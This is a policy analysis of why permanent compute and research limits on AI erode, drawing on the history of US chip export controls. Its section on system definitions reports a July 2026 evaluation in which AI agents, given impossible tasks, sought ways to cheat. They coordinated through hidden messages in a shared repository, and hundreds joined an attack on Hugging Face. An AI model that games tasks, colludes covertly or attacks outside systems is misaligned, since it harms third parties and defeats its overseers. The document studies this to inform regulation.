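Suppose that a dangerous ability takes C FLOP today and that drafters set the limit at C/m, so m is their safety margin. Better methods divide the computation needed by a factor g each year, leaving C/gᵗ after t years. The limit stops working when C/gᵗ = C/m, or gᵗ = m. Taking logarithms gives the time the margin lasts:

t = ln m / ln g

| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | A tenfold margin lasts | A hundredfold margin lasts |
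|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Each time a limit is made ten times stricter, it lasts only the same few months or years longer. To last fifty years at g = 3, a limit would need a margin of 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP today, the limit would have to be about 140 operations, which would ban adding up 200 numbers. The trend can't continue that far, since some minimum of computation must be necessary. Nobody knows that minimum, but Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

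The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability fell. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Across that range, a drafter's tenfold margin could last anywhere from seven months to two years.

Even a precise average would not show sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Researchers measured these rates while research was legal and chips were plentiful, so progress might be slower under a ban. They also measured general performance, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

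A limit on training computation starts to erode before it becomes law. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. At g = 3, a tenfold margin would have shrunk to 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two. Miotti had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ in 2023, and if methods improved threefold a year, MIRI's identical limit two years later was in effect nine times more permissive.

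MIRI's agreement slows this down with a whitelist. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only approved techniques, so a developer who invents a better method can't openly use it in a large run. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and nobody checks their methods. If illicit research continued at g = 3, the computation needed to train a given ability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. At g = 60, it would fall that far in just over a year. Developers could then train a model with that ability without telling anyone.

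### Computation as a first filter

MIRI concedes three weaknesses of computing thresholds, citing a 2024 critique by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. Better data and methods can make a model trained with less computation more capable than one trained with more. It is unclear how much a model's abilities improve from computation spent after pre-training or while it is answering. The rules for counting operations are still unsettled.

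Defenders reply that a rough proxy can still serve as a first filter, used to select models for closer examination rather than to decide whether to ban them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls training computation a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy, and gives a good reason not to rely on capability tests alone. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a limit on computation also stops models with abilities nobody foresaw.

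The defence that a computing threshold is only a filter for closer examination answers the complaint that computing limits are over-inclusive. It works well for the EU, where a developer who crosses the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. But it doesn't address under-inclusion, the more serious problem for a permanent ban, because a dangerous model below the threshold isn't examined further. It also doesn't apply to MIRI's 10²⁴ limit, above which training is banned unless the agency grants an exception.

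### Why drafters turn to research bans

If the limit fails because methods improve, the obvious remedy is to restrict research on them. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it necessary because a limit on computation alone would still let AI improve through better algorithms. They fear steady yearly gains in algorithms, sudden breakthroughs like the transformer, and entirely different approaches that might need little computation from the start.

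Even a tight computing limit would still allow much of the research, because many of the experiments need little computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used in the paper that introduced each one. A cap at the level used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

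These figures omit failed experiments, so the true totals were higher, although researchers under a cap would also have found ways to use less computation. The computation behind new innovations has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so a cap may restrict research more in future. On this evidence, though, a limit on training computation would have done little to prevent the discoveries that made earlier limits obsolete.

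### Defining forbidden research

MIRI's agreement restricts research on:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds;
- the manufacture of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

A division of the new agency classifies each restricted activity as either Controlled (monitored) or Banned. Nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

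The word "dramatically" could exempt most efficiency gains from the ban. Twelve small improvements a year, each raising efficiency by 10 per cent, would multiply efficiency by 1.1¹², or about 3.1, which matches the historical trend without any single dramatic improvement. Scher and colleagues' commentary is much broader than their article, extending the ban to all research that might make AI more efficient to train. On that reading, a student who tunes a standard algorithm slightly better might be breaking international law.

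The exemption for applications has the opposite weakness. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a method for machine translation, which looks like a specific application. An official in 2017 could reasonably have approved the research, because the transformer's general usefulness became clear only later. Research is hard to classify by its results because they aren't known in advance.

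The whitelist replaces a standard with a rule, which is easier to apply because inspectors only have to check whether a technique is on the list, not judge how much it matters. But the whitelist covers only training runs above 10²² FLOP, and experiments on the scale of the transformer paper fall far below that.

The definition also determines how many people the enforcer has to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Interviews and employment checks seem feasible at that scale, and a ban on "dramatic" advances might concern only the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a ban on all efficiency gains would extend beyond them to the millions, perhaps tens of millions, who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

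### Automated research under the British draft

Section 6 of ControlAI's draft bill places few restrictions on human researchers but forbids work towards letting AI do AI research by itself. The draft calls such a goal an "ASI precursor accelerant", meaning an objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if achieved. Ministers must list automated AI research as one and may add other objectives. Automated research would also threaten any limit on training computation, though the draft doesn't contain one. Barnett notes that AI systems able to do research could make rapid algorithmic progress simply by running, without any large training run for inspectors to find.

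The offence is to work intentionally on enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person has specified or approved those things before each material stage.

Numbering errors in the clause make its definition of material autonomy refer to itself, but the clause's meaning is clear enough. A conviction carries the same penalties as one for developing superintelligence.

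In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If Anthropic were doing this work in Britain under ControlAI's law, a prosecutor could probably prove the first condition easily. A system that leads research almost certainly influences its methods, and a quarter of a major laboratory's work is arguably "substantial".

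The second condition would decide the case, not the 26 per cent figure. "Human supervision" could mean that a researcher approves Claude's plan before each stage, in which case the work is legal and would be legal even at 100 per cent. It could also mean that Claude chooses and runs experiments overnight and a researcher reviews them in the morning, in which case Anthropic may be committing a serious crime, even if the review is excellent.

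Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep directional control, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Directional control would not be enough under section 6, because setting the goal does not amount to approving the methods that the system chooses.

However, approval may be easy to fake. The draft's test for precursor skills, in the previous section, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 does not. A laboratory could employ someone to approve a hundred research plans a day without reading them. A court might insist on genuine approval, but defence lawyers would point out that the drafters knew how to exclude nominal approval because they had done so in the previous section. The phrase "material stage" will also cause problems as research speeds up, because a stage that once took a month might take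 an hour.

Proof would have to come from inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a survey of how staff used the company's model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Logs showing who approved what, and when, would be much better evidence, so a law like section 6 should require laboratories to keep them.

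METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Section 6 has a similar gap. Suppose researchers carefully approve every stage, but AI assistance lets them finish ten times as many projects. No system acts with material autonomy, yet the computation needed for dangerous abilities may fall much faster. The American bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" would cover this case, but also much present-day AI. ControlAI chose the narrower and more workable test. It offers valuable protection for human control over research, but it would not keep a computing limit effective.

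### The biology model under computing and research limits

The hypothetical biology model's two training runs, of 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²² FLOP, are below MIRI's thresholds for prohibition. Both still need written approval, unless the agency's carve-out for medical technology gives them a presumption of approval. In the EU, the model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, but the duties for general-purpose AI would not apply if it can only handle biology. Its training used less than a hundredth of the compute set as California's threshold.

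The approval requirement would soon stop covering models this capable, even if the law stayed the same. The pre-training run was 50 times larger than MIRI's monitoring threshold. At g = 3, somebody could train a model that is just as capable, and just as useful for weapons, below that threshold after about 3.6 years. At g = 60, they could do so after less than a year.

MIRI's research ban allows the developer's vaccine research, but it might not allow a new training method invented for the model if the method also worked for general-purpose AI. The thousand copies don't breach section 6 of ControlAI's draft by planning laboratory experiments, because that is biological research. They could breach it if the developer used the results to train the next version, since section 6 counts generating data to improve an AI system as AI research. If the copies chose the experiments for that purpose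 and nobody approved the choices beforehand, the developer could be guilty of automating AI research.

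## How performance limits in export control lists go out of date

Limits on training computation are too new to have much of a record, but limits on computer exports have a long one. Since the early 1990s, the United States has used numerical performance limits to restrict exports of fast machines, first supercomputers and later AI chips. These controls are weaker than a ban because exporters can apply for a licence to ship machines above the limit. Officials have revised the limits often and have twice changed the unit of measurement.

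### Millions of theoretical operations per second

From 1991 the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The early limit of 195 MTOPS had risen to 1,500 by the mid-1990s. In January 1996 the government raised the general limit to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers. Civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

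That limit rose to 20,000 in February 2000 and 28,000 that August, according to *Export Controls* (2000) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the limit reached 85,000 in January 2001 and that the president announced an increase to 190,000 a year later. The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

The August 2000 increase shows that officials chose these limits by estimating what computers would soon be widely sold, rather than how much computing a weapons designer needs. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. Officials thought they couldn't control a machine that common, so they set the limit slightly above its rating.

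A 1998 law also required the president to report on every militarily significant use of computers up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on such machines, but GAO found that the president's report covered only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one of 28,000. The study warned that a program might also run on a weaker machine than the one it was found running on. Still, raising the limit did not make those 47 applications less useful to a foreign army.

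Export controls can tolerate rising limits because part of their aim is relative. The government wanted American forces to stay ahead, and a limit that rises with the market can serve that purpose if the American lead rises too. A ban on means of mass killing can't raise its limit this way, because computing power that is enough to design a plague is still enough when it is widely sold.

### Linked machines and a bad measure

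The 28,000 MTOPS limit was obsolete before it took effect. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported that people were linking ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". One Indian facility on the American list of buyers that might divert equipment to weapons programmes was advertising its own cluster design.

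Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software its operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The limit on single machines therefore still made extra work for a foreign weapons laboratory that used a cluster instead. But when the Clinton administration relaxed the limits for the last time, it conceded that it could do little about clusters, according to LinuxSecurity's *US Government Throws in Towel on Computer Export Limits*.

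MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

GAO collected a dozen alternatives, and some of them would tempt anyone drafting a permanent limit:

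- Officials could count processors instead of operations, so that faster processors would not make the limit obsolete. But the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.
- They could use a standard speed test. The result would depend on which operating system the customer installed, and industry representatives said that designers could get round any fixed test.
- They could require a licence for any machine fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers.

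The last idea keeps the limit up to date, because the limit moves whenever the list does. But it would be useless in a ban on a fixed danger, since a machine powerful enough to be dangerous would become legal as soon as 500 others were more powerful.

### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new unit. The United States and Japan had proposed the change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export lists, and the other members had agreed unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, explained the reasons in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). MTOPS had come to overrate machines built from ordinary processors relative to true supercomputers. Exporters sometimes needed trade secrets to calculate it, and even then experts could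 disagree about the answer.

The new formula adds up the speeds of a machine's processors, with a weight for each:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is how many trillion additions and multiplications a processor can do each second on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights reflect the share of theoretical speed that each type achieved in practice. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The limit for most destinations was initially 0.75 WT.

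The guide's examples show how the new measure treated clusters. A common AMD processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and did two operations per cycle, so its R was 0.0052 and it contributed 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors therefore rated 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. Someone could connect the same number of processors of that speed by joining 1,024 four-processor servers with ordinary Ethernet cables, but under the guide's rules a cluster on a standard network rates no higher than its fastest single server, here 0.00624 WT. The new measure mostly didn't count clusters. This was realistic, since nobody could stop people from buying servers and cables, but it left the gap that GAO had complained about.

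The restriction to 64-bit arithmetic caused a different problem. The formula suited supercomputers running physical simulations, which often need high-precision numbers. But a processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers rates zero, so a chip built only for the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic of AI training would rate zero no matter how fast it is.

Changing the number could not have fixed this, but Wassenaar members kept raising the limit after their meetings in 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015, according to official notices such as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). The measure remains in use alongside the newer AI rules. In August 2026, American exporters had to state a computer's adjusted peak performance when they applied for a licence, according to regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

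### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the bureau introduced controls aimed at AI chips going to China. They use a measure now called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second. Each operation consists of one multiplication and one addition, so the formula doubles MacTOPS to count both. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. An Nvidia H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 495 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast but the bit length halves, so its TPP stays about the same. Designers therefore can't avoid the limit by using shorter numbers, as they could under the 2006 formula.

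### Chips designed to the limit

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on processing and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip in wide use at the time, met both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, but the A800 was still a first-rate AI chip and was legal to export to China.

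Much of the rule's weakness came from requiring two features together, because a designer can escape such a definition by giving up whichever feature customers value less. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence however slowly it communicated.

A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone would still have let a company split one forbidden chip into four permitted ones and sell them together. The 2023 rule therefore added *performance density*, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. To stay below that density, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 would need more than 270 square millimetres of silicon, which is expensive. Sandler,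 Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) described the package as closing loopholes and noted press reports that further updates would come at least once a year.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a full-sized chip with most of its processing power removed. It had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. A lower tier of the 2023 rule began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, so the H20 fell just over 1 per cent below the threshold, which was surely deliberate.

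The H20 was poor at training models but good at running them, because Nvidia had given it faster memory than the H100. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. The rule limited processing and density but not memory speed. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory itself to the control list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In April 2025 the government also required a licence for the H20, but it changed its mind within a few months.

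### The rules in force in late 2026

The government then raised a limit, as it had in the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporting these chips to China still requires a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. The new TPP limit is more than four times the old threshold of 4,800.

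The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the limit is again just above that of a chip a company wants to sell. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the change by saying that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology".

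The January rule does guard well against chips like the H20. It applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so a company can't design a new chip to fit. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers.

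A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Controls on physical exports had not stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, according to the Associated Press in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule doesn't change the technical parameters for the chips themselves (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). But it can apply to chips already installed in a data centre if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

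Twelve million TPP is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Chip designers can't get around a limit on total TPP by making weaker chips, because ten weak chips count the same as one chip with ten times the TPP. But 12 million is a generous limit. Running at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic, that much hardware could do 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's proposed limit for a training run, in about 15 days.

### How long the limits lasted

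| Limit | In force | Duration | Why officials changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 MTOPS | January 1996 to July 1999 | 3 years 6 months | Ordinary machines caught up |
| 20,000 MTOPS | February to August 2000 | 6 months | Ordinary machines caught up |
| 28,000 MTOPS | August 2000 to January 2001 | 4 months | Ordinary machines and clusters |
| 85,000 MTOPS | January 2001 to January 2002 | 1 year | Ordinary machines and clusters |
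| 190,000 MTOPS | January 2002 to April 2006 | 4 years 3 months | The unit no longer ranked machines correctly |
| 0.75 WT | April 2006 to the agreement of December 2009 | 3 years 8 months | Ordinary machines caught up |
| Link speed of 600 gigabytes a second | October 2022 to November 2023 | 1 year 1 month | Chips designed to the limit |
| The 2023 limits, as applied to the H20 | November 2023 to April 2025 | 1 year 5 months | Chips designed to the limit, with fast memory |

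Another limit, set in July 1999, lasted seven months. Including it, the median is 13 months. The limits stayed in the rules for these periods, but some stopped working much earlier. The link-speed limit was in force for 13 months but worked for only about one. The 190,000 limit lasted longest, but perhaps only because clusters had left little reason to dispute it.

The causes in the last column are different problems. When ordinary machines reach the limit, it still measures the right thing, but enforcing it would mean controlling goods on sale everywhere. This happens without anyone trying to evade the law. In the 1990s, officials could also plan for it because they knew six months ahead which processors were coming.

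Designing to the limit is deliberate and much faster, and a published number makes it easier. It also creates new products. The A800 and H20 were not on the market when officials wrote the rules that permitted them, so officials surveying existing chips would have found nothing wrong with those rules. Makers of illegal drugs similarly alter molecules to escape a list, although Nvidia was a public company selling openly to customers the government allowed it to serve.

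A performance limit's failure is hardest to notice when its parameter no longer measures what matters for use. Adjusted peak performance still ranked computers sensibly by their 64-bit arithmetic while the most strategically important computing moved to shorter numbers. Nobody had evaded the measure, and exporters could calculate it as easily as before. TPP may be becoming outdated in the same way, because it ignores memory speed, which matters more as a larger share of computing goes to running models instead of training them. The bureau decided to add a bandwidth limit in January 2026, which suggests that it agrees.

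### Buying time

A limit that fails within a year or two can still be worth having for the delay it causes. Delay was an explicit aim of the chip rules. Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 package as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI". A series of short-lived limits can keep a rival behind for as long as officials keep writing new ones.

How much a limit delays a project depends on the project's size. Matching the processing power of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, along with the electricity and space to run them, so the limit adds heavily to a large laboratory's expenses. It matters less to a small one. The hypothetical biology model needed 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Running at half speed, a thousand H100s would finish that in just under two weeks, and a thousand H20s in about three months. The chip limit would therefore delay the model's developer by about ten weeks,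 which is unlikely to stop anyone who wants a weapon.

The time is valuable only if somebody uses it, and governments could use it to work on vaccines, repair software or improve inspection. Ansari argues that chip controls depend on the authorities being able to detect diversion through other countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing either. Hardware that could help is years from widespread use. It is practicable because a few manufacturers dominate advanced chip-making, and he warns that the period in which they do so is getting shorter. On this view, it is reasonable to adopt a limit that some buyers can evade as a way to reach a better one.

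That is a defence of temporary limits. Errors in the table's limits were tolerable because each limit would be replaced. The drafters of a permanent ban have to choose a limit that will never need replacing, and nothing in this history suggests that they could.

### A permanent hardware limit

If Congress had made the 195 MTOPS limit permanent, exporters would have needed a licence for a desktop computer by August 2000, when an ordinary processor ran at 15 to 20 times that limit. As machines improve, a fixed hardware limit tends to cover more and more harmless computers. Limits on training runs tend to miss more and more dangerous models, because better methods need fewer operations. A permanent ban that used both kinds of limit would have both problems.

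An enforcer could keep a hardware limit at its original level indefinitely, even as computers on the market became faster. This would avoid the mistake of August 2000, when the limit rose although the military uses hadn't changed. But it would eventually require licences or inspections for machines in homes, schools and hospitals, and the narrow enforcer proposed would become very intrusive. This would happen sooner if the original limit were lower.

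Drafters can do more about products designed to fall just under the limit. They should expect companies to build such products for any published number, so they need to consider how dangerous the best legal product could be, not just how dangerous today's legal products are. They can hire chip designers to look for ways around the draft before it becomes law. A competent team would probably have proposed the A800 within a day, since it only required slowing the links on an existing chip. Drafters can also follow the January 2026 rule and exempt only products that already exist on a fixed date. The exemption would become less useful as those products aged, but nobody could widen it by inventing a new one.

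This kind of testing finds only workarounds for uses that people already have in mind. Designers trying to get around the 2006 formula would have looked for cheaper ways to run physical simulations, because governments worried about those. They would have had little reason to propose a chip that was useless for those simulations but did enormous amounts of 16-bit arithmetic, the sort of chip governments were trying to control in 2022.

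## Prohibited capability assembled from permitted components

In the 1990s, American officials applied export limits to each computer separately, so people could link permitted machines into clusters more powerful than the limits allowed. A ban on dangerous AI can fail in the same way. A model that passes every test may become dangerous when somebody trains it a little further, gives it tools or runs a thousand copies of it, and each of those steps may also be legal.

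### The closure problem

Testing items one by one works only if the permitted items are *closed under combination*, meaning that any combination of permitted items is also permitted. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible example of a set that isn't closed. Let u₁ and u₂ be permitted abilities and f a forbidden one. Anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can get f, but neither is enough alone. Then:

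- {u₁} is permitted, because it doesn't lead to f;
- {u₂} is permitted for the same reason;
- {u₁, u₂} is forbidden, because it leads to f.

If one company has u₁ and another has u₂, an inspector will correctly pass both. If the companies then work together, they have the prohibited capability, although neither has changed its product. Inspecting each company more carefully would not have helped.

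Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. The problem arises only when an ability requires several others at once. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of AI systems using software tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found such a requirement in 42.6 per cent. The tasks were ordinary, so this is evidence that joint requirements are common, but it doesn't show that dangerous ones are.

An enforcer can't simply test every combination, because twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations in all. Spera proposes listing the *minimal unsafe sets*, the combinations that lead to something forbidden but wouldn't if any one component were missing. A group of AI agents is then unsafe exactly when its agents' pooled abilities include one of these sets.

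This rule is exact, and quick to apply once the list exists. But compiling the list can take impractically long for large systems, and it would keep growing as new technology appears. Publishing the list would also show attackers what to combine.

In Spera's model, every part of a safe combination is also safe. An enforcer could therefore test the largest assembly that anyone may build and, if it is safe, approve all its parts at once. This idea is useful but limited, because real systems contain restraints as well as abilities. Removing a filter that blocks dangerous requests makes an assembly smaller but more dangerous.

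### Capability added after training

Limits on training computation don't count most of the ways to make a finished model more capable.

| Way of adding capability | What the developer or user does | What a training limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Adjusts the model's weights again | The computation for the new training |
| Distillation | Trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one | Training the new model, but not producing the outputs |
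| Tools | Connects the model to software, a memory or laboratory equipment | Nothing |
| More computation in use | Lets the model reason for longer or make many attempts | Nothing |
| Many models together | Divides the work and shares the results | Nothing |

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured several of these gains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using problems from an American mathematics competition. Further training on problems with checkable answers raised the share one model solved at the first attempt from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common of many answers, which requires more computation but no more training, raised it to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which then solved 72.6 per cent. The same small model solved only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on its own attempts at problems.

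Gains can also take little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its score on the same competition from about 27 to 50 per cent. Making it reason for longer added another seven points. The chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, one four-thousandth of the 10²³ that the draft treaty allows for post-training.

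These results are in mathematics, and the training may mainly have drawn out skill the models already had. That possibility matters little to an enforcer unless the original inspection would have found the skill.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to use more computation when running a model. The model can follow one line of reasoning for longer, or it can produce many independent answers from which a person or program must choose. The paper's theory reproduces a pattern from earlier experiments, in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. If ten times the computation added 8 percentage points, a hundred times would add 16. A model that scored 50 per cent for an ordinary customer would then score 66 per cent for one who used a hundred times as much computation, and whether a ban on models scoring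 above 60 per cent covered it would depend on how much computation the customer used.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that none of this extra computation counts towards the thresholds in the EU's AI Act or President Biden's revoked order. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. He cites no measurement for these figures, but if he is right, such a model could be trained without exceeding the draft treaty's main limit.

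The treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". This is understandable, because a ban on better prompts would apply to anyone who learned to phrase a question well. But the exclusion also exempts better tools and better ways for copies of a model to cooperate.

### Which combination is the system

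A ban on dangerous combinations must first define what it regulates. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft US House bill from the office of Rep. Obernolte, defines an AI model as a set of parameters. Giving a model tools doesn't change its parameters, so under this definition it remains the same model. ControlAI's draft bill instead regulates the "AI system", which includes the software around the model.

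The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for both definitions. On 8 July, OpenAI started a cyber evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a repository they all installed software from. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

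METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks but gave the others useful information. A test of single agents would miss this advantage, because an agent that ruins its only attempt can't use what it learned.

METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and because OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. But the investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

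Suppose a ban covers any AI system that can break into a well-defended company without human help. An enforcer could apply the ban to a single agent, to a group of agents, or to the group and its tools.

A single agent is easiest to test, because it has one set of weights and one transcript. But METR's finding doesn't show whether any one agent could have carried out the attack alone. If none could, a ban applied to each agent separately would have permitted all of them.

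The group is a better match for what happened, but its boundaries are unclear. More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours, others arrived in batches on 10 and 11 July, and many stopped early on 12 July. They did not share one set of weights or one task. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of the assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. A definition that required central command might therefore not cover the group, although one that required only that the agents worked together would.

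The group also depended on the software repository. Counting tools as part of the system gives a more accurate picture of what the system can do, but it could make the repository's maker a developer of a forbidden AI. The definition should count tools when assessing capability without making every supplier responsible for the whole system.

Nobody designed this group, so there was nothing to inspect before the evaluation began. An inspector would have had to predict that supposedly isolated agents would find one another. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no general prediction method can always succeed, even for a single agent. The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem but concerns an agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer and runs a dangerous program only if another program finishes.

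If memory and running time are limited, a method exists, but it can take impractically long. Franco and Gershenson also find that agents can each be provably safe alone but unsafe as a group. Likewise, someone could divide a harmful project among several models that each passed inspection.

Access to a general-purpose computer is as much an obstacle to checking an agent as the model itself. An agent that can use only a calculator and a railway timetable is far easier to check than one that can run any program. A permanent ban could restrict some agents to narrow tools like these, but they would lose the ability to write and run programs, which is much of what makes agents useful.

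### Rules for counting things together

An *aggregation rule* specifies when separate parts or acts count together as one. Existing rules and drafts use very different tests.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold covers extensive retraining, but it would not cover the 26-minute training run in *s1*, which used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind the original model.

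The same rule can affect harmless work on small models. If a hospital took a small general-purpose model and trained it for half as long again to read medical notes, it would become a provider, even though its model was far weaker than many that companies modify without crossing the threshold. But if ten companies modified a model one after another, each using 30 per cent of the original computation, none would cross the threshold on a literal reading, even though together they would have used three times the original amount.

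**Connections between chips.** The draft treaty groups chips together if any one of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total;
- they form a network that performs work together.

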